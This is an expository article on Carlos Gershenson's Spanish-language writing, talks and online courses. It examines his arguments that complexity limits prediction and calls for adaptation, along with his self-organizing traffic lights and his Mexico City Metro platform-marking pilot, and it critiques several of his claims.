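# Carlos Gershenson's public writing and talks in Spanish on complexity, cities and artificial intelligence

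## Who Gershenson is and how he reaches Spanish-speaking audiences

Carlos Gershenson is a Mexican computer scientist who studies complex systems, such as cells, cities and markets, whose parts affect one another so much that studying them separately does not reveal what the whole will do. He also explains the subject in Spanish to people outside the field (*divulgación*). Since 2009 he has argued that interactions limit prediction, so people should build systems that can adapt to unexpected events. His main examples are traffic lights and the Mexico City Metro. He has also spoken to general audiences about artificial intelligence, which he expects to extend people's abilities without replacing them.

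Gershenson trained as a computer engineer in Mexico City and took a master's degree at the University of Sussex. He received his doctorate, on the design and control of self-organizing systems, from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in 2007. Francis Heylighen supervised it, according to the Centrum Leo Apostel's page *Carlos Gershenson Garcia*. From 2008 to 2023 he worked at IIMAS, the institute for applied mathematics and systems research at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM). He headed the institute's computer science department from 2012 to 2015. He is now a professor at Binghamton University in New York State. His own page, *Carlos Gershenson*, lists his term as president of the Complex Systems Society as 2024 to 2027. He had been the society's vice-president secretary since 2021.

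Most of his datable work for Spanish-speaking audiences comes from the UNAM years, and UNAM produced or reported a good deal of it.

### The four words he starts from

Gershenson sets out his vocabulary most plainly in his undated lecture slides *Complejidad*, apparently for a class in Pamplona. The homework on the last slide is to find three examples of complex systems.

He begins by conceding that complexity is hard to define. He then draws on the Latin *plexus*, interwoven, to describe a complex system as one whose parts are difficult to separate. His first example is a cell, though he doesn't elaborate. What a protein does in a cell depends on the molecules around it, which depend on others in turn. A biologist who had studied every molecule alone in a test tube still couldn't tell whether the cell was about to divide.

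Interaction, the influence of one part on another, is the most important idea in his account. Gershenson holds that interactions produce new information and new variables that nobody will find by looking at the parts alone. One of his examples is the brain. Knowing that a single neuron receives signals and either fires or doesn't is not enough to explain how a brain recognises a face, because recognition depends on how very many neurons affect one another.

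He also shows his students the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, which illustrates the point in a way anyone can check. It runs on a grid of squares, each alive or dead, and has only two rules. A live square stays alive at the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead square comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive. A pattern of five live squares called a glider will travel diagonally across an empty grid indefinitely, although neither rule involves movement and the squares themselves stay in place. The word "new" is debatable here, because the rules and the starting pattern together determine everything that follows. It is safer to say that the information is missing from the squares taken one at a time.

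Gershenson calls a system self-organizing when its behaviour comes mainly from the interactions among its elements, rather than from a single element or an outside source. In an ant colony, for example, an ant that has found food lays a scent on its way home. Other ants follow the scent and add to it, and a busy trail forms without any ant planning it.

Gershenson's slides give the same eight examples, in the same order, for both complex systems and self-organizing systems: cells, brains, cities, the internet, a stock market, an insect colony, an ecosystem and a biosphere. The two terms are defined differently, though. Complexity is about how hard the parts are to separate, while self-organization is about where the behaviour of the whole comes from. Soldiers on parade, for example, react to one another constantly, but their pattern comes from the officer giving orders. Cities are a harder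 case because they have mayors and planning offices, so whether they are self-organizing depends largely on how one reads the word "mainly". Gershenson seems comfortable with that, and adds that self-organization depends partly on the observer, and so on how we want to describe a phenomenon.

The fourth word is adaptation, a system's ability to change its behaviour when something disturbs it. When a main road closes in a city, for example, drivers try other streets, some leave earlier or take the train, and after some days the traffic settles into a new pattern without anyone having assigned the routes. Gershenson presumably means only changes that help the system keep working, although read literally his definition would also include a window breaking when a stone hits it. On the same slide, he takes living things as his inspiration and describes systems that search for solutions to problems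 they have not encountered before.

### Essays, slides and talks

Gershenson's other Spanish work keeps returning to his 2009 essay *Enfrentando a la Complejidad: Predecir vs. Adaptar* ("Facing complexity: predicting versus adapting"). In it he argues that when a problem is unpredictable, or changes faster than anyone can compute a best solution, adaptation has to help. He posted an English counterpart, *Facing Complexity*, in 2011, and the Spanish essay reappeared as a book chapter in 2015. His slides for the talk *¿La Complejidad Implica un Cambio de Paradigma Científico?* ("Does complexity imply a change of scientific paradigm?") cover much of the same material and add worked examples on traffic lights, public transport and bureaucracies.

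He has also written for narrower audiences. *Estado del Arte de la Medicina 2013–2014* (Ruelas Barajas and Mansilla Corona, 2015), compiled for the 150th anniversary of Mexico's National Academy of Medicine, collects chapters meant to bring physicians up to date. Gershenson's short chapter proposes a self-organizing health system and includes a section on whether it is feasible. He also wrote an article for *Investigación y Ciencia*, the Spanish-language edition of *Scientific American*, probably published in January 2015.

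That article is absent from UNAM's *Reporte individual* (2025), the university's official record of his output. UNAM compiles the record largely from citation indexes and the register of book numbers, which cover magazine articles poorly. Of the 123 journal items in the record, 121 have titles in English only. The other two appeared in *Cirugía y Cirujanos*, a Mexican surgical journal: one on epidemiology and social networks, and one on "social vaccines" against chronic disease. Four of the book chapters have Spanish titles, all from 2014 and 2015. Spanish-speaking readers therefore have a handful of his essays and chapters, but nearly all the technical research behind them is in English.

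Gershenson does not appear to have had a regular newspaper column, but he has reached Spanish-speaking audiences through one-off events and interviews. On 31 May 2018 he spoke about the past, present and future of artificial intelligence at El Aleph, UNAM's festival of art and science. He took part in a festival debate in 2019, and UNAM's press office has interviewed him.

### The online courses

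His largest Spanish-speaking audience is on Coursera, a commercial platform for online courses, where UNAM offers six that he teaches or helps to teach. The most popular is *Pensamiento científico* ("Scientific Thinking"), with 121,860 enrolments listed on its Coursera page. It aims to help people make better decisions at work, in private life and as members of society, and Coursera describes it as accessible to the general public. The course opens with about half an hour of video on the history of science from antiquity to the present. Later modules cover how truths depend on context and language, how opinions and behaviours spread from person to person, and the limits of science.

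His own specialty is more visible in *Pensamiento sistémico*, a Coursera course on systems thinking that takes about six hours and has 95,028 enrolments. The first module contrasts systems thinking with reductionism, the practice of explaining a thing by taking it apart. Coursera lists two five-minute lectures there on the centre of his argument, one on the advantages and limits of reductionism and the other on the implications of interactions. In the last module, students apply the concepts to an example they choose, an exercise similar to the homework in the slides.

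The third course, Coursera's *Sesenta años de inteligencia artificial* ("Sixty years of artificial intelligence"), introduces the field to beginners. It has 27,594 enrolments and four modules, which cover the field's history, its basic concepts, current developments, and future prospects with their social, ethical and philosophical implications. The title indicates that the course dates from 2016, sixty years after the field's usual starting date of 1956. Unless UNAM has since revised the module on current developments, it predates the language models that most people now mean by AI.

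That course is also the first of eight in Coursera's *Introducción a la inteligencia artificial Specialization*, which Gershenson teaches with Stalin Muñoz Gutiérrez and Wendy Elizabeth Aguilar Martínez. The programme has a different purpose from the thinking courses. In El Universal's report on the launch, *UNAM launches an artificial intelligence course online*, Gershenson said that the job market had a very large demand for AI experts and that more specialists would benefit Mexico. He also said the programme would take the study of AI in the country beyond academic and scientific circles for the first time. El Universal called it a programme for beginners, but Coursera now lists it as intermediate and asks for some related experience. It takes four months at ten hours a week.

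Coursera counts 238,936 learners across the six courses. UNAM lists 51 postgraduate classes that he taught there, the largest with 16 students. The Coursera figure includes everyone who enrolled, whether or not they finished. Enrolments in the three courses above total about 244,000, more than the number of learners, so some people must have signed up for more than one. The ratings are very good (84 per cent of reviewers gave the scientific thinking course five stars), but only about one in sixty people enrolled left a review, and those who give up in the first week seldom do. Even if most of those enrolled watched only a few lectures, the courses would still have reached far more people than any lecture hall could hold.

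He has also taught publicly in English. *Adaptive Computing* (2022), a free online class at UNAM's Centro de Ciencias de la Complejidad (C3), was advertised as open to students anywhere in the world.

### His own words and other people's reports

Readers need to distinguish Gershenson's signed texts (the 2009 essay, the magazine article and the book chapters) from his slides. He wrote both, but the slides are notes for a speaker and easily lose their qualifications. In his conclusions, he writes without qualification that the world is not predictable ("El mundo no es previsible"). Several slides earlier, he grants that chaotic systems, such as the weather, are predictable in theory but not in practice. A listener would have heard him connect the two statements, but someone who reads only the last page would miss the qualification.

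Readers get the festival talks and press interviews through someone else. The fullest account of the 2018 talk is *El ser humano, ¿reemplazado por una máquina?* ("The human being, replaced by a machine?") (Gamiño González, 2018), which C3 published five days later. Jessica Gamiño González, who held a UNAM scholarship at the time, quotes Gershenson often and seems to have listened carefully, but she chose what to include. She left words out of two quotations, including the optimistic one that closes the piece. In one passage she describes what artificial intelligence would involve without attributing the description to anyone, so it could be his view or her own summary.

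The title of Gamiño González's report matters more than the gaps do. Gershenson had called his talk "Artificial intelligence: past, present and future", which suggests a survey. She organised her report around whether machines will replace people, which leaves readers thinking this was the subject of the evening. Perhaps it was, but the session belonged to a meeting on artificial intelligence and creativity, and UNAM's gazette report on the festival (UNAM, 2018) describes Gershenson and three other speakers reflecting on what art made by machines would be like. Gamiño González doesn't mention art, and neither account records what, if anything, Gershenson said about it that day.

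## Why he says prediction needs adaptation

Gershenson begins *Enfrentando a la Complejidad* with the method scientists have used since Galileo, which is to isolate a problem, simplify it until they can write it as mathematics, and solve it. He respects this method and thinks it works for bridges and aeroplanes because engineers have relatively few variables to consider and the specifications stay the same.

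He sees two ways the method can fail. If a problem has too many variables, nobody can check every combination, although optimization (a systematic search for a good solution) may still find an adequate one. The more serious failure comes when the problem changes, because the solution may be obsolete by the time anyone applies it. Often the solution causes the change. For example, when a city widens a crowded road, the faster journey attracts people who used to take the train.

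His other premises explain why he expects change to be normal. In a complex system each part's behaviour depends on the others, so studying one variable alone reveals little. Real systems are also open, meaning that things outside them keep affecting them. He considers almost all problems non-stationary, meaning that they change over time. Survival is one that living things face constantly. Prediction means acting before a disturbance has its effect, while adaptation can happen once it comes. He wants both, and warns readers not to undervalue prediction.

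Gershenson concludes too quickly that a solution will become obsolete just because the system is open. Bridges are open systems too, since wind, rust and lorries all act on them, yet he counts them among the traditional method's successes. Whether a solution becomes obsolete depends on how fast the problem changes compared with how fast somebody can solve it again, and faster computers reduce the time that takes. For example, a navigation app that recalculates a route every minute is optimizing, but to the driver it looks a lot like adapting.

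### Chaos and complexity

Gershenson separates two obstacles to prediction. One is chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they ruin the forecast. In *The Implications of Interactions for Science and Philosophy*, Gershenson (2011) points out that a system can be chaotic without interacting parts. His example is the logistic map, a formula applied repeatedly to a single number. In one version, x becomes 4x(1 − x). Two runs that start at 0.2 and 0.201 are still close after three steps, at 0.289 and 0.298, but after nine steps they are at 0.96 and 0.45.

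The other obstacle is complexity, where interactions introduce variables that nobody specified beforehand. In his example, classical mechanics describes a car's motion well enough, but in traffic the car also meets wet roads, distracted drivers, children playing and street vendors. He doubts anyone could forecast its position accurately more than a couple of minutes ahead. The two obstacles can overlap. Gershenson lists traffic under chaos in his slides, but in the essay he attributes its unpredictability to the number of interactions.

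His standard example of chaos is the weather, and in 2009 he wrote that forecasts could not be reliable beyond a few days. That now looks too pessimistic for large-scale weather. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. When the researchers adjusted the starting conditions of past forecasts to reduce the errors that followed, GraphCast's forecasts had useful skill for up to 27.5 days, about twice the hypothesized limit of two weeks.

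Forecasters can't tune today's measurements to next month's weather, so the experiment does not give them a month-long forecast. Some of the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's own errors, since the same starting conditions helped a second model, Pangu-Weather, much less. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) restricts its findings to large weather systems because it uses a version of GraphCast with a grid of one degree, or about 110 kilometres at the equator.

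In 2011 Gershenson gave a different explanation, attributing the weather's unpredictability more to disturbances from outside the modelled area than to chaos. This explanation suits a regional forecast better than a global one, because a global forecast already covers all the neighbouring weather.

### Laplace's demon

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, later called Laplace's demon, that knew the position and momentum of every particle and could use Newton's laws to work out the whole past and future. Gershenson raises three objections to this idea in *Enfrentando a la Complejidad*.

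He first objects that a complete description of the atoms would not yield phenomena at other scales, such as life, a revolution, a Murakami novel or Rachmaninov's second piano concerto. He asserts this more than he argues for it. A determinist will reply that a demon who could track every particle would know where the ink would land on Murakami's pages, even without the concept of a novel.

His second objection is that a complete model of the universe would have to contain itself, and so contain itself infinitely many times. This objection applies to every real forecaster, since they all live in the universe, but not to a demon who watches from outside.

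The third objection concerns the past. If two different states lead to the same next state, nobody who sees only that next state can tell which came before it. In the Game of Life, for example, an empty grid and a grid with one live square both give an empty grid at the next step. But Newton's laws are reversible, as Gershenson notes in his English version of the essay, so two different exact states never lead to the same one. States merge only in a coarser description, such as one that includes the temperature of a gas but not its individual molecules. Even then, the objection limits only what the demon could know about the past and doesn't affect its forecasts.

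### Two grids that anyone can run

Gershenson's examples of complexity are much simpler than traffic. The first is the Game of Life, in which a horizontal row of three live squares on an otherwise empty grid becomes a vertical row in one step and turns back in the next. The middle square survives because it has two live neighbours, while each end square has only one and dies. The dead squares directly above and below the middle come alive because each touches exactly three live squares, the number needed. No other dead square touches more than two, so the rest stay dead.

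We can tell how this pattern will look after a million steps without running it, because it is horizontal after every even number of steps. Other starting patterns are much harder to predict, and Gershenson says that one has to run the game to find out which structures will emerge.

His second example is rule 110, one of 256 possible rules for a single row of cells. Each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours.

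| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, read as a binary number, is 110, hence the name. Starting from one live cell, the first three steps go like this:

```
   1
  11
 111
1101
```

The combination 001 at the left edge of each row produces a new live cell, so the pattern grows leftwards. In the third step, the middle cell of 111 has live cells on both sides, and the combination 111 gives 0, which makes the gap. Anyone who had seen only 1, 11 and 111 would probably have guessed 1111 instead. The next two rows are 11111 and 110001.

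Rule 254, which Gershenson lists among the simple rules, makes a new cell live unless all three cells above it are dead. A pattern that starts from a single live cell therefore gains one live cell at each end at every step, so we can work out that it has 2,000,001 live cells after a million steps without computing the rows in between. For rule 110, Gershenson says, there is no shorter way to find a future state than to run the system. This is called computational irreducibility, a term he takes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram.

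The claim is weaker than it sounds. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, a philosophical study of irreducibility, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) notes that Wolfram neither defined the idea precisely nor proved it formally. Rule 110 is known to be able to carry out any computation a computer can, given the right starting row, so no single method can predict for every starting row whether the computation will ever finish. Some methods may still work for many starting rows.

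Tabatabaei Ghomi also argues that useful predictions don't have to be exact. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped cells into blocks and, for 240 of the 256 rules, found simpler rules that the blocks obeyed. Rule 146, for example, produces a seemingly random pattern. If one groups its cells in threes and counts a block as live only when all three cells are live, the blocks follow rule 128, which makes every live region shrink steadily from its edges. Sornette (2008), in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, concluded from this work that irreducibility is no obstacle to any empirical science that needs only approximate answers.

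He overstates the case, at least for Gershenson's favourite rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld did find a predictable description of rule 110, but it is just the fact that the sequence 01010 never appears after the starting row, and they call it trivial. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they report other groupings that reduce the work of computing rule 110, but only by a constant factor.

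### Where the new information comes from

Gershenson also made a stronger claim in 2009, that interactions generate information not present in the parts. In the 2011 English version, he added that this information is not present in the initial or boundary conditions either.

That is false for his two automata, at least if information means what one would need to reconstruct the outcome. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) show more generally that for systems of this kind, a description of the rule, the starting state and the number of steps is always enough to reconstruct the later state. For example, someone could compute the millionth row of rule 110 from the eight digits of the rule, a starting row with a single live cell and the number 1,000,000. The computation would be long but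 would need no further information.

In *The Implications of Interactions*, Gershenson replies that the information arises "on the run". The response to each interaction may be fixed, he says, but the order of the interactions is not known in advance. In the Game of Life, though, all the squares update together, so there is no unknown order. Someone who hasn't run the game may not know what will happen, but that is a limit of that person's knowledge. Gershenson could perhaps accept this, since he says his conclusions concern how observers describe the world, not how it is in itself. The stronger claim then amounts to saying that there are no shortcuts.

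In *Emergence in artificial life*, Gershenson (2021) calls information "new" when a pattern departs from what earlier patterns would lead an observer to expect, even if that pattern has been produced before. He measures this on a scale from 0 to 1 using Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a series of symbols is. A fair coin scores 1, a coin that lands heads three times in four scores about 0.81, and one that always lands heads scores 0.

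A completely determined sequence can look random by this measure. If the whole numbers are written one after another, as 123456789101112 and so on, every digit turns up equally often in the long run. The entropy of the digits approaches its maximum, even though the sequence is easy to continue. Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers*, raise this objection to statistical measures in deterministic systems. They prove that whether behaviour in such systems counts as emergent depends on the observer's theory. But they also describe systems whose information grows so fast that it eventually outruns every observer's theory, a result much closer to what Gershenson wants.

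Other researchers defend him more directly. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that a model built up from the small-scale behaviour of the Game of Life failed to predict its large-scale properties, while models fitted afterwards to the large-scale data did much better. This is good evidence against simplified models of the parts, but running the game square by square still produces the correct large-scale properties.

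In *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem*, Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes go further. They imagine a deterministic universe with limited computing power, and a question that would take more computation to answer than that universe could ever perform. A recent theorem suggests that someone inside it might still be able to verify the answer. A robot that acted on the answer would then be using information that nobody could have derived from the parts. They argue only by analogy that such an answer could be found. They also allow that the earlier state of the universe may logically entail the later one, so even their version doesn't put the information outside the initial conditions.

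### Open systems

The stronger claim is more convincing when the system is open. A description of a car's engine and speed leaves out the child who will run into the road, because the child is not part of the car. A larger model could include the child, but it would leave out something else. Kauffman, a theoretical biologist whom Gershenson cites, offers a more radical version in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), which contrasts evolution with billiards. A physicist can list every possible arrangement of the balls before play begins, but evolution keeps creating possibilities that nobody could have listed, he argues, and so no law entails its course. *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) applies the same idea to adaptive systems generally.

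It remains open whether such a list is impossible in principle or only in practice. *Biocosmology* (2022) claims only that it is impossible in practice and notes that some people go further. The practical claim is enough to support Gershenson's advice, because an engineer who cannot list next year's disturbances has a reason to build something that can cope with them, even if the list is possible in principle.

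Adaptation doesn't remove the need for prediction, though. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) adds that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge of the world than coping with new tasks in a familiar one. These results don't cover simple devices that handle a few kinds of disturbance, such as the traffic lights Gershenson proposes. But they suggest that the more a system can adapt to, the more it has to be able to predict. In his slides, Gershenson describes adaptation as a generalization of prediction, which fits these results better than the "versus" in the essay's title does.

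### The sphere, truth and Gödel

Gershenson connects the limits of prediction to the limits of description. He asks readers to picture a sphere that is half white and half black. Each observer sees it from only one side, as a circle. One says the circle is white, another says it is black, and a third says it is half and half. Averaging the answers won't help, because more people may be standing on one side than the other. He concludes that truth depends on context. Since no description is complete, people should expect new aspects to turn up, which is another reason to want systems that adapt.

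Gershenson anticipates the objection that the sphere has a complete description, "half white and half black", which explains what everybody sees. He replies that we happen to know the object is a sphere and can turn it round, but natural phenomena always have further dimensions.

Gershenson answers the charge of relativism in *Enfrentando a la Complejidad* by saying that there is no danger of "wild" subjectivism, because people construct their contexts together and can agree on them. Agreement isn't enough by itself, since a whole town can agree on something false. He gives a better answer in his 2011 paper, where he says that experience shows some descriptions to be right and others wrong. Observers who have settled where they are standing can't choose which colour they see from there.

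His appeal to the logician Kurt Gödel is mistaken. Gershenson writes that every formal system contains statements it cannot prove, fundamentally because a system cannot prove its own axioms. But a system proves its axioms trivially, since stating an axiom can be a complete proof of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the first theorem applies to consistent systems that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic. Each of these contains a statement that it can neither prove nor disprove, and adding axioms always leaves such a statement as long as the result is still a consistent formal system.

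Not every formal system is incomplete. Gershenson illustrates his point with parallel lines, but the logician Alfred Tarski showed that Euclidean geometry, in its standard logical form, can prove or disprove every statement in its language. The geometry does show that changing the axioms can change which statements hold, and that is enough to support his view of truth without Gödel.

### A new way of doing science

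In his slides, Gershenson concludes that complexity is a new way of doing science rather than a branch of traditional science. He doesn't say this of chaos, because he believes complexity, unlike chaos, limits prediction even in theory.

He reaches this conclusion partly by defining reductionism as an approach that ignores interactions. Few physicists would say that describes their work. Newton's theory of gravity is about how bodies act on one another. The three-body problem, which Gershenson says started the doubts about predictability, is also about interactions, and Henri Poincaré studied it with traditional mathematics. Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on blocks of cells is ordinary physics too.

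Methods have changed, however. Researchers who can't solve a model's equations now run it on a computer and study what happens, and Gershenson wants engineers to design for disturbances they can't specify in advance. Whether these changes amount to a new kind of science depends on how much one expects such a science to explain. In a 2021 paper, Gershenson acknowledged that complexity still had no integrated theory, but he thought its advances were already enough reason to abandon reductionism. He also quoted the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who was more cautious: "Reductionism is correct, but incomplete".

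## How he explains self-organization through traffic lights and the Metro

Gershenson's usual example of an adaptive system is a set of traffic lights. Most cities time their lights for the traffic they expect. In a green wave, for instance, the lights along an avenue turn green one after another so that a car driving at a steady speed never has to stop. But the number of cars at a junction changes every time the light does. So in *Self-Organizing Traffic Lights*, first published in 2005, he treats traffic as a problem of adaptation rather than optimization.

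### Six rules for a traffic light

In his slides on complexity and scientific paradigms, which date from about 2011, Gershenson gives every junction sensors and six rules:

1. At each time step, the light adds to a counter the number of cars approaching or waiting at red within a set distance. When the counter reaches a threshold, the light changes and the counter goes back to zero.
2. A green light lasts for at least a minimum time.
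3. If only a few cars are about to cross on green, the light lets them through before it changes.
4. If no car is approaching the green light and at least one is approaching the red, the light changes.
5. If a car has stopped just beyond the green light, the light changes, since more cars would only block the junction.
6. If cars have stopped just beyond the junction in both directions, both lights go red until one direction clears.

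Rule 1 is the main rule. Suppose the threshold is 40. Two waiting cars add 2 to the counter at each step, so the light changes after 20 steps. With eight cars, it changes after 5. Rule 2 can delay either change if the other street hasn't yet had its minimum green time. If no cars are approaching on the other street, rule 4 changes the light at once, regardless of the count.

The same rule gathers cars into groups, or platoons. A car on its own would wait 40 steps. If a second car joins it after 20, the counter rises twice as fast, the light changes after 30 steps in total, and the two drive off together. A platoon of eight that comes within range of the sensors more than five steps before the junction often reaches a green light. Platoons on the crossing streets can pass through the long gaps between platoons.

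In *Self-organizing traffic lights at multiple-street intersections* (2011), Gershenson and Rosenblueth explain that the cars act as signals between the lights, which don't send each other messages. A group of cars leaving one junction sets off the counter at the next.

### The Wetstraat simulation

In *Self-organizing Traffic Lights: A Realistic Simulation*, Cools, Gershenson and D'Hooghe tested rules 1 to 3 on a model of the Wetstraat, a four-lane one-way avenue that carries heavy traffic into the centre of Brussels. They used the region's average hourly traffic counts for working days in 2004. The existing green wave repeated every 90 seconds and gave the avenue 65 seconds of green. They defined waiting time as the extra time a trip took compared with the minimum possible at the speed limit.

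Depending on the hour, cars waited 34 to 64 per cent as long under the self-organizing lights as under the green wave. The daily averages in the slides are 27.85 and 54.63 seconds, respectively. The trip takes about a minute without waiting, so the self-organizing lights shortened it by roughly a quarter.

Gershenson converts the time saved into fuel. With 59,877 cars a day, the 26.77 seconds saved per car add up to about 445 hours. He assumes that an idling engine burns 3.4 litres an hour, so the daily saving is about 1,514 litres. He multiplies this by 365 to get about 553,000 litres a year. The annual figure is too high, because the traffic counts are for working days. On 250 working days the saving would be about 380,000 litres, plus something for weekends. He also treats all the lost time as idling, although some of it comes from driving slowly. Cools and colleagues warn that efficient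 lights could also encourage people to drive, which would increase traffic and pollution.

The comparison also gave the new lights an advantage. They had sensors, which the green wave lacked, and Gershenson and Rosenblueth say we should therefore expect them to win. Cools and colleagues plot only the best settings they found, though they report that a wide range of settings beat the green wave.

### Newer comparisons

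Gershenson came to think that lights following all six rules were close to optimal. In *Self-organizing urban transportation systems* (2009), he simulates a ten-by-ten grid of streets. In light traffic, a green wave works for two of the four directions of travel, but cars going the other two ways stop every three blocks. Under his rules, cars flow freely in all four directions. In an epilogue to the Wetstraat paper, he and his co-authors conclude that little is left to improve in coordinating traffic lights.

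Later simulations suggest that there was more left than that. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, compared his lights with controllers that learn by trial and error in a simulator. They used street networks from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou and one invented network. The average travel times, in seconds, were:

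| Scenario | Fixed timing | Self-organizing | Best learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, first flow | 714 | 559 | 292 |
| Jinan, second flow | 695 | 304 | 287 |
| Jinan, third flow | 661 | 302 | 280 |
| Hangzhou, flat | 700 | 358 | 327 |
| Hangzhou, peak | 972 | 440 | 394 |
| Invented network | 847 | 302 | 222 |

His self-organizing lights beat fixed timing every time but always lost to the best learned controller. At the Hangzhou peak they beat every other method tested, including four other learned controllers. They may have been at a disadvantage, because Gu and colleagues let the rival methods decide only every 15 seconds. If that limit applied to the self-organizing lights, it would have slowed a method meant to react at every step.

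In *LightSim*, Su and Deng (2026) found no rule that worked best everywhere. On simulated streets from six cities, self-organizing lights came first in San Francisco, a green wave in Shanghai, and a method called MaxPressure, which compares the queues before and after a junction, in the other four. On a grid of 16 junctions, a learned controller got 19,723 vehicles through, the green wave 18,218, and the self-organizing lights 15,833. But Su and Deng describe their self-organizing lights as simply extending a green while cars approach, and don't mention the counter from rule 1.

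In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the average delay per vehicle was 50.69 seconds with fixed timing, 41.52 with ordinary lights that respond to cars, and 27.22 with a learned controller. These results support Gershenson's general claim that lights should respond to the traffic in front of them, but not the claim that his six rules are nearly the best way to do it.

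All of this was done in computer simulations. Cools and colleagues mention that British engineers had used a similar method successfully for years, but only at isolated junctions, so its use there did not test coordination between junctions. They write in the epilogue that they were planning a pilot with real traffic. A May 2018 press bulletin (UNAM, 2018) still listed the self-organizing lights among the team's proposals, and no street test appears to have followed.

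### Why trains bunch together

Passengers who arrive at random wait least on the platform when trains come at equal intervals. *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gershenson, 2019) explains why such intervals don't last. Suppose trains run every two minutes, ten people a minute arrive at each platform, and each person takes a second to board. A train on schedule picks up 20 people in 20 seconds. A train that arrives a minute late finds 30 people and leaves 70 seconds late. The next train arrives on time, finds only 10 people and leaves 10 seconds early. After one station, the gap between these two trains has shrunk from 120 seconds to 40.

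He demonstrated this in a talk at C3, UNAM's complexity centre, in April 2017. Colchado Flores (2017) reports in *La movilidad urbana en la Ciudad de México* that up to four vehicles in Gershenson's computer model reached a station together, the first ones full and the last ones nearly empty. When demand was high, adding vehicles produced more bunching.

His remedy comes from ants, which attract one another with scent. A train instead leaves an "antipheromone", which holds the next one back. This is a number at each station that grows with the time since the last train left. If it is larger than the distance to the train behind plus an allowance for the people waiting, the train at the platform has fallen too far behind the one in front, so it leaves, even if some people haven't boarded. Otherwise it keeps boarding until the platform is empty. In the example above, the late train would leave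 some of its 30 passengers for the emptier train behind it.

The resulting intervals are uneven, and passengers wait somewhat longer on the platform. But keeping intervals equal means holding every train at a station for the same fixed time, however few people board, so trains often stand idle. If a passenger waits 40 seconds longer on the platform under the ant rule but saves ten seconds at each of ten stops, she arrives a minute earlier. Gershenson calls this the "slower is faster" effect, a phrase he also applies to crowds, where people who rush for an exit get out later than people who walk.

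He calls the rule's performance "supraoptimal", which overstates it. As he points out in his own slides, the standard theory covers only waiting time in stations. His rule outperforms that theory's best solution on a different measure, the duration of the whole journey. In *Living in Living Cities* (2011) he compares existing public transport to a diseased heart, either too regular to adapt or too irregular to be efficient.

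In *Modelos y simulaciones multi-escala de sistemas de transporte público*, a doctoral thesis that Gershenson co-supervised, Carreón Vázquez (2018) adapted the rule to a simulation of the Mexico City Metro's Line 1. Average travel time on the simulated line fell by 18 per cent at moderate demand and by more when stations were crowded, and the line recovered quickly from a 15-minute breakdown. As of the May 2018 bulletin, the team was still looking for a real line to try it on.

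### The markings at Balderas

The Metro did adopt a simpler idea, which was to mark the platform. Carreón Vázquez had first proposed reserving some doors for getting on and others for getting off, and that proposal won a prize from the Metro in 2014. It would have required almost everybody to move along inside the carriage, but he observed that only about four passengers did. Passengers had to do much less when the platform was marked. Páramo (2017), in *Resultados positivos del proyecto para el Metro*, says that the team had analysed more than 80 hours of video. In a simulation with 80 people getting off and 80 getting on, the two flows stopped colliding if the people on the platform waited for about 4.6 seconds.

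Tania Pérez Jiménez, an industrial designer, drew the final version. Two guide lines and a row of circles mark the space to leave clear in front of each door, and an arrow in a black waiting area points towards the side of the door. On 3 and 4 December 2016, a team that included Gershenson stuck down 72 copies at Balderas station on Line 1, one for every door in both directions.

The pilot ran from 5 to 16 December, with police and civil protection staff there to explain it. Passengers formed queues from the first day. According to Sánchez Ramírez (2019), in *Ciudades auto-organizadas*, Gershenson later said the team "never told them to line up" and only wanted the doors kept clear. Some queues in the women's section grew to 30 people or more. Queues also formed on the opposite platform, which had no helpers.

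### What the pilot measured

According to UNAM's reports, the markings cut boarding and alighting time by 10 to 15 per cent and door-closing time by 15 to 25 per cent. The figures match the thesis, but they come from very little data. Carreón Vázquez compared the morning peak on 6 December with the same hours on 20 and 26 October, so the ranges reflect two days before the markings and only one after. People took 14.5 seconds on average to get off and on in December, against 16 and 17.1 seconds in October, but this was measured only in the women's section. Doors took 9.28 seconds to close, against 12.37 on 20 October.

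Carreón Vázquez had no comparison station and reports no adjustment for the time of year or for how many passengers got on and off. The helpers may also have had an effect themselves. Trains stood at Balderas for longer on 6 December than on 20 October, an average of 54 seconds against 41. He attributes this to six long delays unrelated to the platform, which is plausible, and he measured each stage of the stop separately for this reason. Still, nobody observed the line carrying more trains. He recorded 101 and 96 intervals between trains on the October mornings, and 93 and 87 on two mornings of the pilot.

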